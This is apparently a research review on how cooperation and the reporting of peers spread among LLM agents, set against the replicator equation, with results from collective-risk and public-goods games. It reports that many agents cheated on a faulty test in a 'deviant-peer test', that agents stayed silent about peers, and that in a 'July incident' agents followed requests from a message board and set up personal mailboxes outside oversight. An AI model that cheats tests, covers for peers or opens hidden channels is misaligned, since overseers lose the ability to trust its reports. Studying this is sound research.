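The replicator equation doesn't require agents to notice payoffs, since agents that follow a fixed rule can still multiply or disappear. Whether agents respond to payoffs matters when an organisation expects them to change their own behaviour, for instance after it announces a fine for not reporting.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this sensitivity in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with a known probability. If players care only about average payoffs, the group does best by contributing nothing when that probability is below one half. Above one half, the group does best by reaching the target exactly, for example with 20 units from each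 player.

The table shows average contributions when all six players run on the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt told the model that only its own final payoff mattered.

| | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
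| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Without a stated goal, four of the five models gave away much of their money even when there was no risk to avert. Stating the goal mostly stopped this, except with Grok 4.20. But even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. A strong dislike of risk could explain contributions when the risk was 10 per cent, but not when it was zero.

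Ignorance of the payoffs doesn't explain this well either. When the researchers asked separately which option paid more, three of the models mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, yet they contributed about the same at all positive levels. The models responded more to other players than to risk. When four of them played with scripted partners who always contributed the same amount, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in their contributions, and risk explained at most 5 per cent. Even so, across all five models, only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners contained exactly the play that would have earned them the most.

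Huynh and colleagues also cite their 2026 study of payoff scaling, in which language models cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as the stakes rose, contrary to evolutionary predictions. Raising every payoff by the same factor speeds up the evolution described by the replicator equation but doesn't change its outcome.

Some older models came closer to the self-interested behaviour that game theory predicts. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, agents could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without such sanctions. Among models without extended reasoning, average contributions ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 of 20 tokens. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed an average of 5.4 and 9.2 tokens, respectively.

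More reasoning did not always reduce cooperation. Contributions by o3-mini rose from 9.3 at its low reasoning setting to 12.6 at its high one. The models without extended reasoning also rewarded others much more often than they punished them, whereas people in a similar experiment punished more than they rewarded. A model's willingness to contribute is therefore poor evidence that it will help enforce a norm. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

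Avalon-M1 did respond to enforcement. When agents could punish one another in a public goods game, they contributed 94 to 97 per cent of their money throughout training. Without punishment, contributions fell from 81 per cent at step 100 to 31 per cent at step 150, then partly recovered. In a stag hunt that needed six of eight agents to cooperate, the share that cooperated fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. The agents increasingly said they chose the guaranteed payoff because it was safe. The same concern for safety keeps a lone witness silent when several reports are necessary.

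### Experiments with larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three language models to write strategies for public goods, collective-risk and shared-resource games, some with a selfish aim and some with a collective one. They then simulated a population of 512 users, who tended to copy the model and aim that earned others more. They compared groups of 4 and 64, and the larger groups ended up mostly selfish, with low average payoffs.

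The payoffs also changed with group size. In the public goods game, the share of each contribution that returned to the contributor fell from a half in groups of 4 to about 3 per cent in groups of 64. The collective-risk game required half the group to contribute, which meant 2 agents in groups of 4 and 32 in groups of 64. Both changes discourage cooperation in the models described earlier. The experiment therefore doesn't show how reporting would change if a team grew but each report protected every witness as well as before.

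The size of the whole population also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that population size changed the outcomes of a coordination game, in ways that differed between models. Above a critical size, simulations matched the predictions of deterministic equations, with separate basins of attraction for competing outcomes. This supports using such equations for large populations of language models, provided that researchers first measure how the particular model behaves.

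### Training, copying and deployment

The share of agents that report can change through training, copying between agents, or developers' choices about which models to deploy. Each process favours a different kind of success, so a norm could spread under one and decline under another.

Training is the closest match to the replicator equation because it favours whatever raises the reward, and Zarov and colleagues compare their model's shared weights to a gene pool. Avalon-M1 provides the most direct evidence that reporting can change during training. The gap between the Claude models and the others in the deviant-peer test probably also comes from training, since all seven models faced the same tasks and instructions. The gap shows that developers can produce models that usually report a peer, but not which part of the training is responsible. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the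 training of the agents in the July incident had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why the agents followed requests from the board, but the investigation didn't examine it.

Copying can spread behaviour among agents within hours, without any change to the models. During the July incident, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and others saw it and did the same. Reporting to a human might have spread the same way, but no agent made a report that others could copy.

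Agents don't necessarily copy whoever scores highest. In the deviant-peer test, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated when the scripted peer was silent, 66.2 per cent when it admitted cheating and 55.7 per cent when it described an honest solution. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed most, from 78 per cent with a silent peer to 98 per cent with a cheating peer and 45 per cent with an honest one. The honest peer had said that one of its tests still failed, so the agents that followed its example copied a teammate with a worse score. Under the replicator equation, the higher-scoring behaviour should have spread. The honest peer disclosed only its own failed test, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents also copy a teammate that reports somebody else.

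Discussion may spread behaviour more effectively than the threat of exclusion. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), small language models played public goods games in groups of four. They could talk before contributing, rate one another and form groups according to the ratings. Discussion had almost six times as large an effect as partner choice on how much low contributors corrected themselves in the next round. But it didn't reliably raise average contributions, so it mainly made the agents more alike.

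*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents' tendency to adopt the majority's opinion stays about the same, or grows slightly, as the population increases from 20 to 500 agents. As in Henrich and Boyd's model, such conformity would sustain whichever is already more common, reporting or silence.

Which models get deployed depends on what developers and their customers measure. In the deviant-peer test, a developer who kept the models that passed the most tests would have dropped both Claude models, because they refused to cheat on the faulty test, and would have lost six sevenths of the reports about peers. A developer who read the final reports might have made the opposite choice. Ordinary coding tasks have honest solutions, so the penalty for honesty would normally be smaller.

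It also matters which other agents developers compare an agent with. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their collective-risk games to simulate selection among the five models. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute less than its teammates. At 90 per cent risk, groups then reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if the model was chosen at random. When 30 agents played in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Groups made up only of that model always reached the target.

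Within a group, the member who contributes less always earns more, which is also why small populations discourage cooperation in the stag hunt. Ranking agents against their own teammates would create the same bias against contributing, while comparing them across many teams would reduce it. The simulated winners changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one candidate, so the results don't predict which model would win in practice.

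The same selection rule can have opposite effects on different models. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better-earning half of the agents survived each generation and advised newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. The way each model wrote new strategies may have caused some of the change. The replicator equation omits this effect because it assumes that strategies are copied unchanged.
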